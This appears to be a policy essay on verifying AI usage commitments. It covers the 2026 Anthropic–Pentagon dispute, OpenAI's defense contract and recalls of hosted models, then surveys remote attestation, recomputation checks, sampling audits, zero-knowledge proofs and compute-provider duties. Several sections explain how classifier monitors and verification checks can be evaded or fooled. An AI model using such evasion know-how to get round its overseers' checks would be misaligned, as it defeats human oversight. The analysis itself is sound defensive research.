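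Google both develops and hosts its Gemini models. For Claude on Google's and Amazon's clouds, Anthropic's documentation in 2025 advised customers to log their own prompts for at least 30 days so that they could investigate misuse. Turning on the log did not give Anthropic or the host access to its contents. Arrangements can therefore differ between two models on the same cloud, or for one model on two clouds, so a developer may be able to check a promise on one platform but not on another.

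Hosts promise to keep prompts from the developer because some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may be unable to use a model if a second company can read their prompts. But the promise also prevents the developer from seeing patterns that no single host can see. Someone could split a request for a dangerous procedure across three hosts, and each host would see only a harmless fragment. A reseller can hide the end user even from the host. A host and developer can compromise by running the developer's classifier inside the host's network and sending the developer only scores or counts. The developer can then tell that something is wrong, but it needs the host's help to find out what.

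### Claude on classified networks

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned promises about a system that Anthropic did not run. Anthropic had ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were not part of any accord, but Anthropic faced the same difficulty as a signatory, because the Pentagon and its suppliers decided what Claude did.

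*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and the AI platform of Palantir, which builds software for the military. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but it kept the two red lines.

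Anthropic could do very little to check whether the Pentagon followed its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that a monitoring program gave each one, and the program could not intervene. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a deployed model. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before approving it.

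Anthropic still influenced Claude Gov through training, which affects what a model will refuse. But a model that sees one request at a time often cannot tell whether the person in a photograph is American or what the user will do with its answer.

### A question about a raid

In early January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials monitoring the operation had Claude on their screens, although Albergotti thought it played no meaningful role. Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Palantir held one of their regular check-ins. A senior defense official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official discussed the raid there, and that a Palantir executive concluded Anthropic disapproved of its technology being used that way. Palantir reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

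Anthropic called this account false. It said it had not discussed the raid with industry partners or expressed concerns to them, outside routine technical discussions.

The court record does not settle the disagreement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation. The executive was speaking to a software vendor that supports Pentagon operations, a description that fits Palantir. But Judge Rita Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the work. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

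Whichever account is right, Anthropic had no means of its own to find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to the policy. If the official's account is right, Anthropic learned about the use of its model by talking to a contractor, and a single question alarmed its customer. Anthropic says it did not ask.

### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating since autumn 2025 over GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law.

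On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

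Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, though the Pentagon and others had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

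The designation rested partly on the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic lacked the control to do either. By the time the case reached judgment in California, the government had largely dropped that argument and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns adversaries who might covertly sabotage a system, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

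The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers anyone who may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control. That reading requires no bad motive, because what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

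The government had conceded that Anthropic could not manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas had signalled this view at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling counsel to forget about a real-time "kill switch", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

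Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is certain to be a manipulator, not merely a risk, once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants signatories to keep control, because a company could be excluded for being able to enforce its promise. The majority might answer that the statute leaves the Pentagon free to accept such restrictions, but a supplier could then safely enforce only the limits its customer still agrees with.

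The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid its contractors to use it in defense work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

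### Whether a supplier may judge an operation

The Pentagon holds that suppliers should have no say in how it uses technology during operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the constitutional argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

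This argument has considerable merit, because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and a company in San Francisco will rarely know enough about an operation to judge it. Military planners told Albergotti they feared that they would rely on a Palantir product and discover in the middle of an operation that a rule from Palantir's supplier prevented its use. He compared AI developers with the maker of a fighter jet, which warns the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but does not demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it.

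Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology case by case. The red lines were general limits that the Pentagon could accept or refuse in advance. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a customer does not, which is why the fighter-jet maker gives its warning.

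However, someone has to apply a general limit to particular cases. If Anthropic promises that nobody will use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, someone must decide whether a given database search counts. Anthropic cannot verify its own promise if the Pentagon decides, but if Anthropic decides, it is judging an operation, at least in part. One of Anthropic's attempts at flexibility raised this problem. According to Michael, the company's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call Anthropic in real time to request an exception to a red line. The Pentagon later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in its chain of decisions.

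Reviewing use afterwards would be less intrusive. An inspector with a security clearance could examine a sample of records each month and report breaches without delaying any operation, but this would not stop a breach in progress.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and that its own limits were easier to enforce because it would keep control of the system.

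The models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI would choose and run the safeguards, including classifiers that it could update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI said this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines.

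On paper, this is a much stronger position than Anthropic's, but the claim that compliance can be verified is hard to accept in full. A classifier can recognise a request to track a named person in Ohio, but it would struggle with a request to find patterns in a table of anonymous location records, because whether that request is allowed depends on who the people are and how the agency obtained the data. Keeping the model off drones also does not stop an officer from passing the model's list of targets to a drone that runs other software.

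The volume of requests is another difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classified network sends the model a million prompts a day, and ten of them cross a red line. The classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one lawful prompt in every thousand. It produces about 1,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1% are genuine. If a cleared reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them takes 168 hours a day, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the workload, but the classifier would miss more of the ten.

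OpenAI also relies on a host. CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* reports that the company agreed in March to sell its models to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud, including for classified work. If Amazon's staff operate those machines, OpenAI needs Amazon to leave its safeguards in place and pass on what they detect, unless OpenAI can use the hardware to verify remotely which software is running.

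OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. Doing so to a military customer in wartime would hurt OpenAI, and Anthropic's experience gives it reason to expect retaliation. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company that can block requests and update classifiers during an operation also seems closer to "manipulating" a system than Anthropic was, though the Pentagon's consent protects OpenAI for now.

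### The wording and its critics

The published extract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a principle Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. It forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit depends partly on rules the Pentagon writes. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the only dated policy in the extract is the directive on autonomous weapons, which leaves some room to argue about whether the other rules are fixed in the same way.

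The surveillance clause at first covered only Americans' "private information", which did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and expressly covers commercially acquired data. This closed the gap, but "intentionally" makes a breach harder to prove, because a classifier can detect what a user asked for but not why.

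OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders could not tell whether this assurance was in the binding contract, because OpenAI had not released the contract. When pressed online, an OpenAI official answered that she had no obligation to share contract language. Amodei was harsher, calling the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that reached the press and later the court record.

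The Intercept has since obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes deals from July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes, along with later amendments. Only OpenAI's contract reflects a deployment on classified networks.

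An expanded version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of a version labelled P00003. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI says that the document was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the executed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denied agreeing to the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked "draft". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

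The documents do not prove that OpenAI accepted the clause. If it did, the model's own refusals would do less to protect the red lines, and more would depend on the classifiers and cleared staff. Even a lawsuit to obtain the executed contract did not show the public what it contained.

### Taking a hosted model back

Another part of the argument for control is that a developer can recall a model it has not given away. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Nobody could have withdrawn models whose weights were already on thousands of private computers.

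When a developer recalls a model from a cloud host, the host has to close the endpoint, end any private deployments it runs for particular customers, and delete its copies of the weights, including backups. The developer can check that the endpoint is closed by sending it a request, but normally has to trust the host's word on the rest. A host that expects the model to return has a reason to keep the weights, since reopening an endpoint is much quicker than installing the model again.

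The June order is weaker evidence about a recall that a developer wants for its own reasons. A host that defies an export-control order risks breaking the law, but one that is slow to meet a developer's request risks only a contract dispute. Customers may also press the host to keep the model running, especially if they have built products on it.

Whether a developer can switch off a model depends heavily on who operates the machines it runs on. Anthropic could not have switched off Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems, whatever it thought of the Pentagon's conduct. Hegseth's February order even required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Within four months, the government had told Anthropic to keep one model available and to withdraw two others.

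## The case for demanding technical proof

When a host reports that it has deleted a recalled model, or that a developer's misuse classifier is still on, the developer usually has to trust the report. The developer could avoid this by running the machines itself, but that would be expensive. Supporters of technical proof would leave the machines with the host and ask it for evidence that the developer can check remotely and that a dishonest host would find very hard to fake.

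Supporters argue that technical proof is the cheapest way to raise *p*, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty. Companies make few audit visits, but a computer can check a host's evidence every hour. Much of the evidence is also digitally signed, which makes a breach easier to prove later. The available methods differ mainly in price and in what the developer still has to trust.

### Remote attestation

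Normally, a host's administrators can read and change anything on their own machines. Some processors can lock them out of a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, by encrypting its memory with keys that the host never holds. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what is running inside that area:

1. The developer computes a hash of the software it expects the host to run. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file at all.
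2. When the host's machine starts, the processor computes the hash of the software it actually loads. Engineers call this the measurement.
3. The developer sends the machine a random number. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, so the host cannot reuse an old report.
4. The developer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and compares the measurement with its own hash.

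Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a set-up in which Intel's main processor and Nvidia's GPU each produce a signed report. The GPU releases the session keys only after the reports pass the check.

The measurement at start-up may not cover the model's weights, which the server loads afterwards. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way around this, in which the server software computes a hash of the weights and adds it to the signed evidence. The software is open source, so anyone can read the code and confirm that it computes the hash correctly. A developer checking its own host has an easier task, because it wrote the software and knows what the expected measurement represents.

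Attestation has little effect on performance if the host sets it up well. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 machine with the protection on and off. Protection reduced how much text the machine could produce by about 1–3% with well-configured software, but by 30–40% with some standard software. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%.

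Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the developer still has to trust the chip makers, their signing keys and their firmware. Song adds that GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, a serious gap given how much AI the two companies host. Someone with physical access to a machine can also defeat the protection by fitting a device to its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that well-guarded data centres resist such attacks better, but guards protect less well against the host itself, because it employs them.

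### Committing first and recomputing later

A developer can also check a host's work by repeating some of it. The host publishes a fingerprint of each computation as it answers, before it knows which answers the developer will check. The developer then picks some answers at random, runs the same prompts through the same model on a machine it trusts, and compares the results.

An ordinary hash will not work as the fingerprint, because AI models rarely give exactly the same numbers twice. GPUs add long lists of rounded numbers in varying order, which slightly changes the total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different outputs. An honest host would fail a test for an exact match, so the developer needs a test that tolerates rounding errors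 but detects a different model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Rounding disturbs large activations less than small ones, so the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass and compares its own 128 values with the host's. This is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time.

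The verifier rejects the answer if, among other things, more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software never produced more than 28 such mismatches. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed, and when they substituted a different model, nearly all of them did. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the method's use in a project that trained a model partly on machines owned by untrusted parties. The project checked random batches of their work, rewarded the valid ones and penalised the rest.

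TOPLOC has two weaknesses that matter for AI commitments. Ong and colleagues say that it does not reliably detect small changes to a prompt or light retraining of a model, and light retraining may be enough to weaken a model's refusals. A host can also produce an answer another way and then run the real model over it once to get a valid fingerprint. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated the text.

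Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes the second gap by checking the choice of words. To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds random noise and takes the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the host and the verifier use the same seed, the verifier can compute the noise for itself and measure

δ = (highest total among all tokens) − (total of the token the host returned)

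Suppose the verifier's highest total is 12.40, for "large", and the host returned "big", which has a total of 12.38. The gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. If the host had returned "red", with a total of 7.10, the gap would be 5.30 and would need another explanation. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

In tests on three models, more than 98% of an honest host's tokens matched exactly. A few hundred tokens were enough to detect a host that had stored the weights in a much coarser 4-bit format to save money. Subtler cost-saving changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and on one model the basic version of the test missed a slight change in the randomness setting when host and verifier used different chips. The method requires nothing extra from the host except its seed. Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which uses a fingerprint of the model's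 activations. It detects the 4-bit format within two to four tokens but cannot show that the model chose the words.

All these methods require the verifier to have the weights and the prompt. The developer of a closed model has the weights, but its hosts have often promised customers not to share their prompts. The developer could send test prompts disguised as ordinary traffic, or have an attested machine inside the host's network recompute the answers and report only whether each one passed.

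### How many answers to check

Suppose a host deviates from its promise on a share *f* of requests, and the developer checks *n* requests at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest answer, so the chance that at least one check lands on a deviation is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a host uses a cheaper model on 5% of requests, a developer that checks 60 requests will catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60).

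| Share of requests affected | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |

As a rule of thumb, a developer needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95% chance of catching a host that cheats on a fraction *f* of requests. At the same rate of cheating, 3,000 checks give the same chance of detection whether the host answers a million requests a day or a billion. A host that cheats to save money takes fewer checks to catch, because it has to cheat often to save much.

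Sampling is poor at catching rare, deliberate breaches. If a host gives one favoured customer a version of the model without safeguards, and that customer sends ten of every million prompts the host handles, the developer needs to check about 300,000 prompts to be reasonably sure of catching one. The developer also has to sample from all the host's traffic, because its own test prompts would never reach that customer's version.

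The formula assumes that a check always detects any deviation in the request it examines. If it does so only with probability *d*, then *f* × *d* replaces *f*. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a host that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that detects 1% of the cheating. The product is 0.1%, so the auditor again needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the host.

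### Checking a model without seeing its weights

IMMACULATE is meant for an auditor who is not allowed to see the model's weights, such as one acting for a government or for customers. The company running the model first publishes a fingerprint of it, then sends with each answer a fingerprint of the scores used to choose each token. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer until the answer arrives, then reveals itself and demands a proof of how far the recorded scores for that request are from those of a high-precision run of the fingerprinted model. Small differences suggest rounding, while a pattern of large ones suggests that the company used a cheaper model or a coarser number format.

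In Guo and colleagues' tests on four models, the check flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed in a coarser format. They estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. They propose running 3,000 audits a day and allowing up to three flags, so an honest company would almost never fail. They cautiously estimate that a company cheating on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance of failing on any given day, and so less than a 3% chance of passing ten days in a row.

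Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but the company has to do it for only a tiny share of requests. The prototype ran the proofs inside a protected Intel processor, so it still relied on Intel. The design would also accept a purely mathematical proof.

The threat model is narrower than many AI commitments require. Guo and colleagues assume a company that cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests and cannot tell the auditor from other customers. They exclude a company willing to spend more to serve a different model, such as one without safeguards for a valued client.

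### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the technique works for AI models. The host first commits to the model's weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations in whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all.

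Most of the calculation consists of very large sums, which the host can prove correct with a procedure called sumcheck. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the host replies with a short polynomial. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms (2^20) takes 20 rounds. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false reply will almost certainly differ from the true one at a point chosen at random. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the host proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

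The verifier can check the finished proof in milliseconds to seconds and has to trust only the mathematics and the software, not any chip maker. Most of the computing work falls to the host, which has to account for every intermediate number in a form of arithmetic that AI chips handle slowly.

The time needed to generate a proof has fallen quickly. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list a system from the vendor Attestable that handles a model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, or about 38 seconds for 2,000 tokens. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter and token that are 40 to 64 times shorter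 than those of zkLLM, a system from 2024. Part of that gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable does not yet hide the model's weights.

Proving an answer still takes far longer than producing it. Song reports that the efficient system FlashProve needs 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read in the same text. Proof is also slow for a contractor that retrains a model. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single training step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

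Song also objects that most of these systems prove a whole-number copy of the model, while the host serves customers with the original. Over a long answer, the outputs of the two can diverge, and an honest host then cannot produce a valid proof. FlashProve-Next, Song's alternative, commits to the model as the host actually runs it and proves a random sample of the steps within each answer. At the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Song defends this by arguing that realistic cheats, such as switching to a cheaper model, make nearly all the steps wrong. Lowering the share a host could skip to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

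Verifiers can get faster proofs if they accept weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the host commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the parts that the verifier picks. A zkLLM proof for the same model takes 388 seconds. The faster method assumes that a different model would produce visibly different numbers, which the paper supports with experiments rather than a mathematical proof.

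A developer that holds the weights can usually check its host's answers by recomputing a sample of them, which takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. These proofs are more useful to the developer when the host is not allowed to disclose the prompts, because a proof can hide the prompts as well as the weights. They also suit outsiders who will never see the weights.

### Signed records from resellers

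Requests often pass through several companies before they reach a model, and each can change them. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that every company in the chain sign a record of what it did. The customer's software computes a hash of the request, and the company that issues the answer signs a statement linking this hash to a hash of the answer. A reseller that altered the request, perhaps by adding instructions, signs a receipt with the hashes from before and after the change. The customer can then check that the hashes match from one receipt to the next. When an answer arrives in pieces, each piece's hash feeds into the next, so the customer can detect a missing or reordered piece.

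Signatures add little overhead, and AEX works with the request formats that companies already use. But Guan states that the records do not prove which weights produced the answer, that no hidden instructions were present, or that the signing company was honest.

Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, run the reseller's routing program inside a protected processor, where the customer can verify it by remote attestation. The customer sends rules with each request, for example to use provider A and switch to provider B only if A times out. The program refuses any route the rules don't allow. It then signs a record of the providers it tried, the usage they reported, the expected charge and a fingerprint of the answer. In tests, the program added less than half a millisecond to 95% of requests, and a prototype on Amazon's cloud completed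 30 live requests. The record shows which provider the program contacted, but not what that provider ran.

*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a reseller chose an eligible model and made only approved additions to the request, without revealing the reseller's private selection rules. The model's provider signs a certificate for the answer. Proving the choice takes about 22 seconds on average, but most of that happens while the model runs, so the customer waits about four seconds longer. The guarantee depends on providers being honest, signing their answers and not colluding with the reseller.

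All three designs mainly protect customers from resellers, whereas a developer enforcing a usage policy wants to know about the customers. It could accept resold traffic only with signed records of the businesses each request had passed through. However, a reseller could hide its customers by leaving out the records and sending their requests as if they were its own.

### When nobody trusts the host

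A host can pass every test described so far and still keep a second copy of a model on machines it has not disclosed. Attestation shows what one machine is running, and sampling covers only the requests that the host reports answering, so neither can prove that a host deleted a recalled model.

This problem dominates proposals for international agreements, where the host may be a rival state with strong reasons to cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors must confirm both that the AI work a state has declared follows the rules and that there is no large undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Their proposal covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

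They recommend six layers of verification:

- Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do, much as in remote attestation.
- Network taps, which both sides have inspected, intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
- Whistleblower programmes give staff a safe way to report violations.
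- Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Each state's intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

The sensors help detect hidden work that ordinary spot checks miss. In a hypothetical example, power readings imply that a data centre performed 100 units of computation in a month. The state declares jobs worth 70 units, and inspectors confirm them by re-running samples on a small cluster that both sides guard. The state then has to explain the other 30. A cloud host's customers could in principle use the same accounting, but running a recalled model may take only a few machines, far too few to show up in such readings.

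Several imperfect layers can together provide strong verification. If each of the six had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, a violator would escape all of them with probability 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a state that makes its own chips and intimidates its own engineers could weaken several layers at once.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can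 expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Which model ran, and what it was for

Critics can accept all of this and still object that technical proof verifies the wrong thing. It shows which model ran, but many commitments concern who used the model and for what. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, attestation could have confirmed that the Pentagon's machines were running the correct version of Claude Gov, which nobody doubted. It could not have shown whether an analyst used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, because the signed measurement is the same whatever the model is used for.

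Defenders reply that attestation covers all the software in the protected area, and the developer can put its safeguards there, such as the classifiers that OpenAI wants to keep in place on Amazon's cloud. If the server software answers only after the classifier has screened the prompt, a correct measurement shows that screening takes place. The software could also sign a daily count of blocked requests without disclosing any prompts. This is a good answer for rules that a classifier can apply, but attestation doesn't show that the classifier's decisions were correct.

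The technique can also verify some of a contractor's work. *Attestable Audit* describes a protected machine that runs a standard test on a model and signs the score together with a hash of the weights. A testing firm that used such a machine could not run only half the agreed tests and claim to have run them all. But much safety testing consists of people trying to make a model misbehave, and a processor cannot verify how hard they tried.

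The other main objection is that the host has to take part. It must buy suitable chips, install the software and hand over its fingerprints or seeds, and a host that plans to cheat has reason to refuse. Defenders have a stronger reply here, at least for closed models, because the developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. A host that refuses then cannot run the model at all. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a scheme of this kind in June 2025, which they called an early sketch, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. If machines had to request the key again at every restart, the developer could also recall a model by withholding it. The host's encrypted copies would then be useless, unless it had already broken into the protected area. noze notes that Nvidia itself says its protection does not cover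 sophisticated physical attacks.

Withholding the key works only if the developer can do without the host. A large cloud company may prefer a competitor's model without such conditions. The Pentagon, which objected to one supplier's contractual limits, seems unlikely to accept software that enforces such limits automatically.

The developer of an open-weight model has no key to withhold, so it cannot demand proof from those who redistribute the model. A redistributor could still use attestation to prove that it serves the original release with its refusals intact, and some business customers might pay for that assurance. Someone who has trained the refusals out has no reason to offer such proof.

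## The case for putting the duty on the third party by law

Contracts and technical proof both require the third party's consent. Supporters of legal duties conclude from this that a private signatory cannot police everyone who handles its model, and that legislators should bind cloud hosts, resellers and redistributors directly.

A law can raise both the chance of a penalty, *p*, and its size, *F*. Public authorities can demand records that a supplier would refuse to show a customer, and they can fine a firm they have no contract with. A law also binds competitors at the same time. Some customers will leave a cloud company that asks who they are if a rival doesn't ask, but they would have to go abroad if every cloud company in the country had to ask.

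### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments already use private firms to enforce rules on their customers. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for compute providers, the companies that rent out the computers on which developers train and run advanced models. There are far fewer of these companies than banks, and each typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator could reach much of the industry through a handful of them. The duties would apply only to customers who use very large amounts of computing power.

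Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles:

- As securers, they protect model weights and other secrets from theft.
- As record keepers, they store information on who rented which machines, so that authorities can trace an incident afterwards.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they declared.
- As enforcers, they slow, restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

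How well a provider can verify anything depends on what it can see. Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
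| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| Code, training data, settings | No, by design | The provider cannot see it anyway |

The billing records alone set a ceiling on what a customer can have done. Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, so the total cannot exceed

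10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10^25

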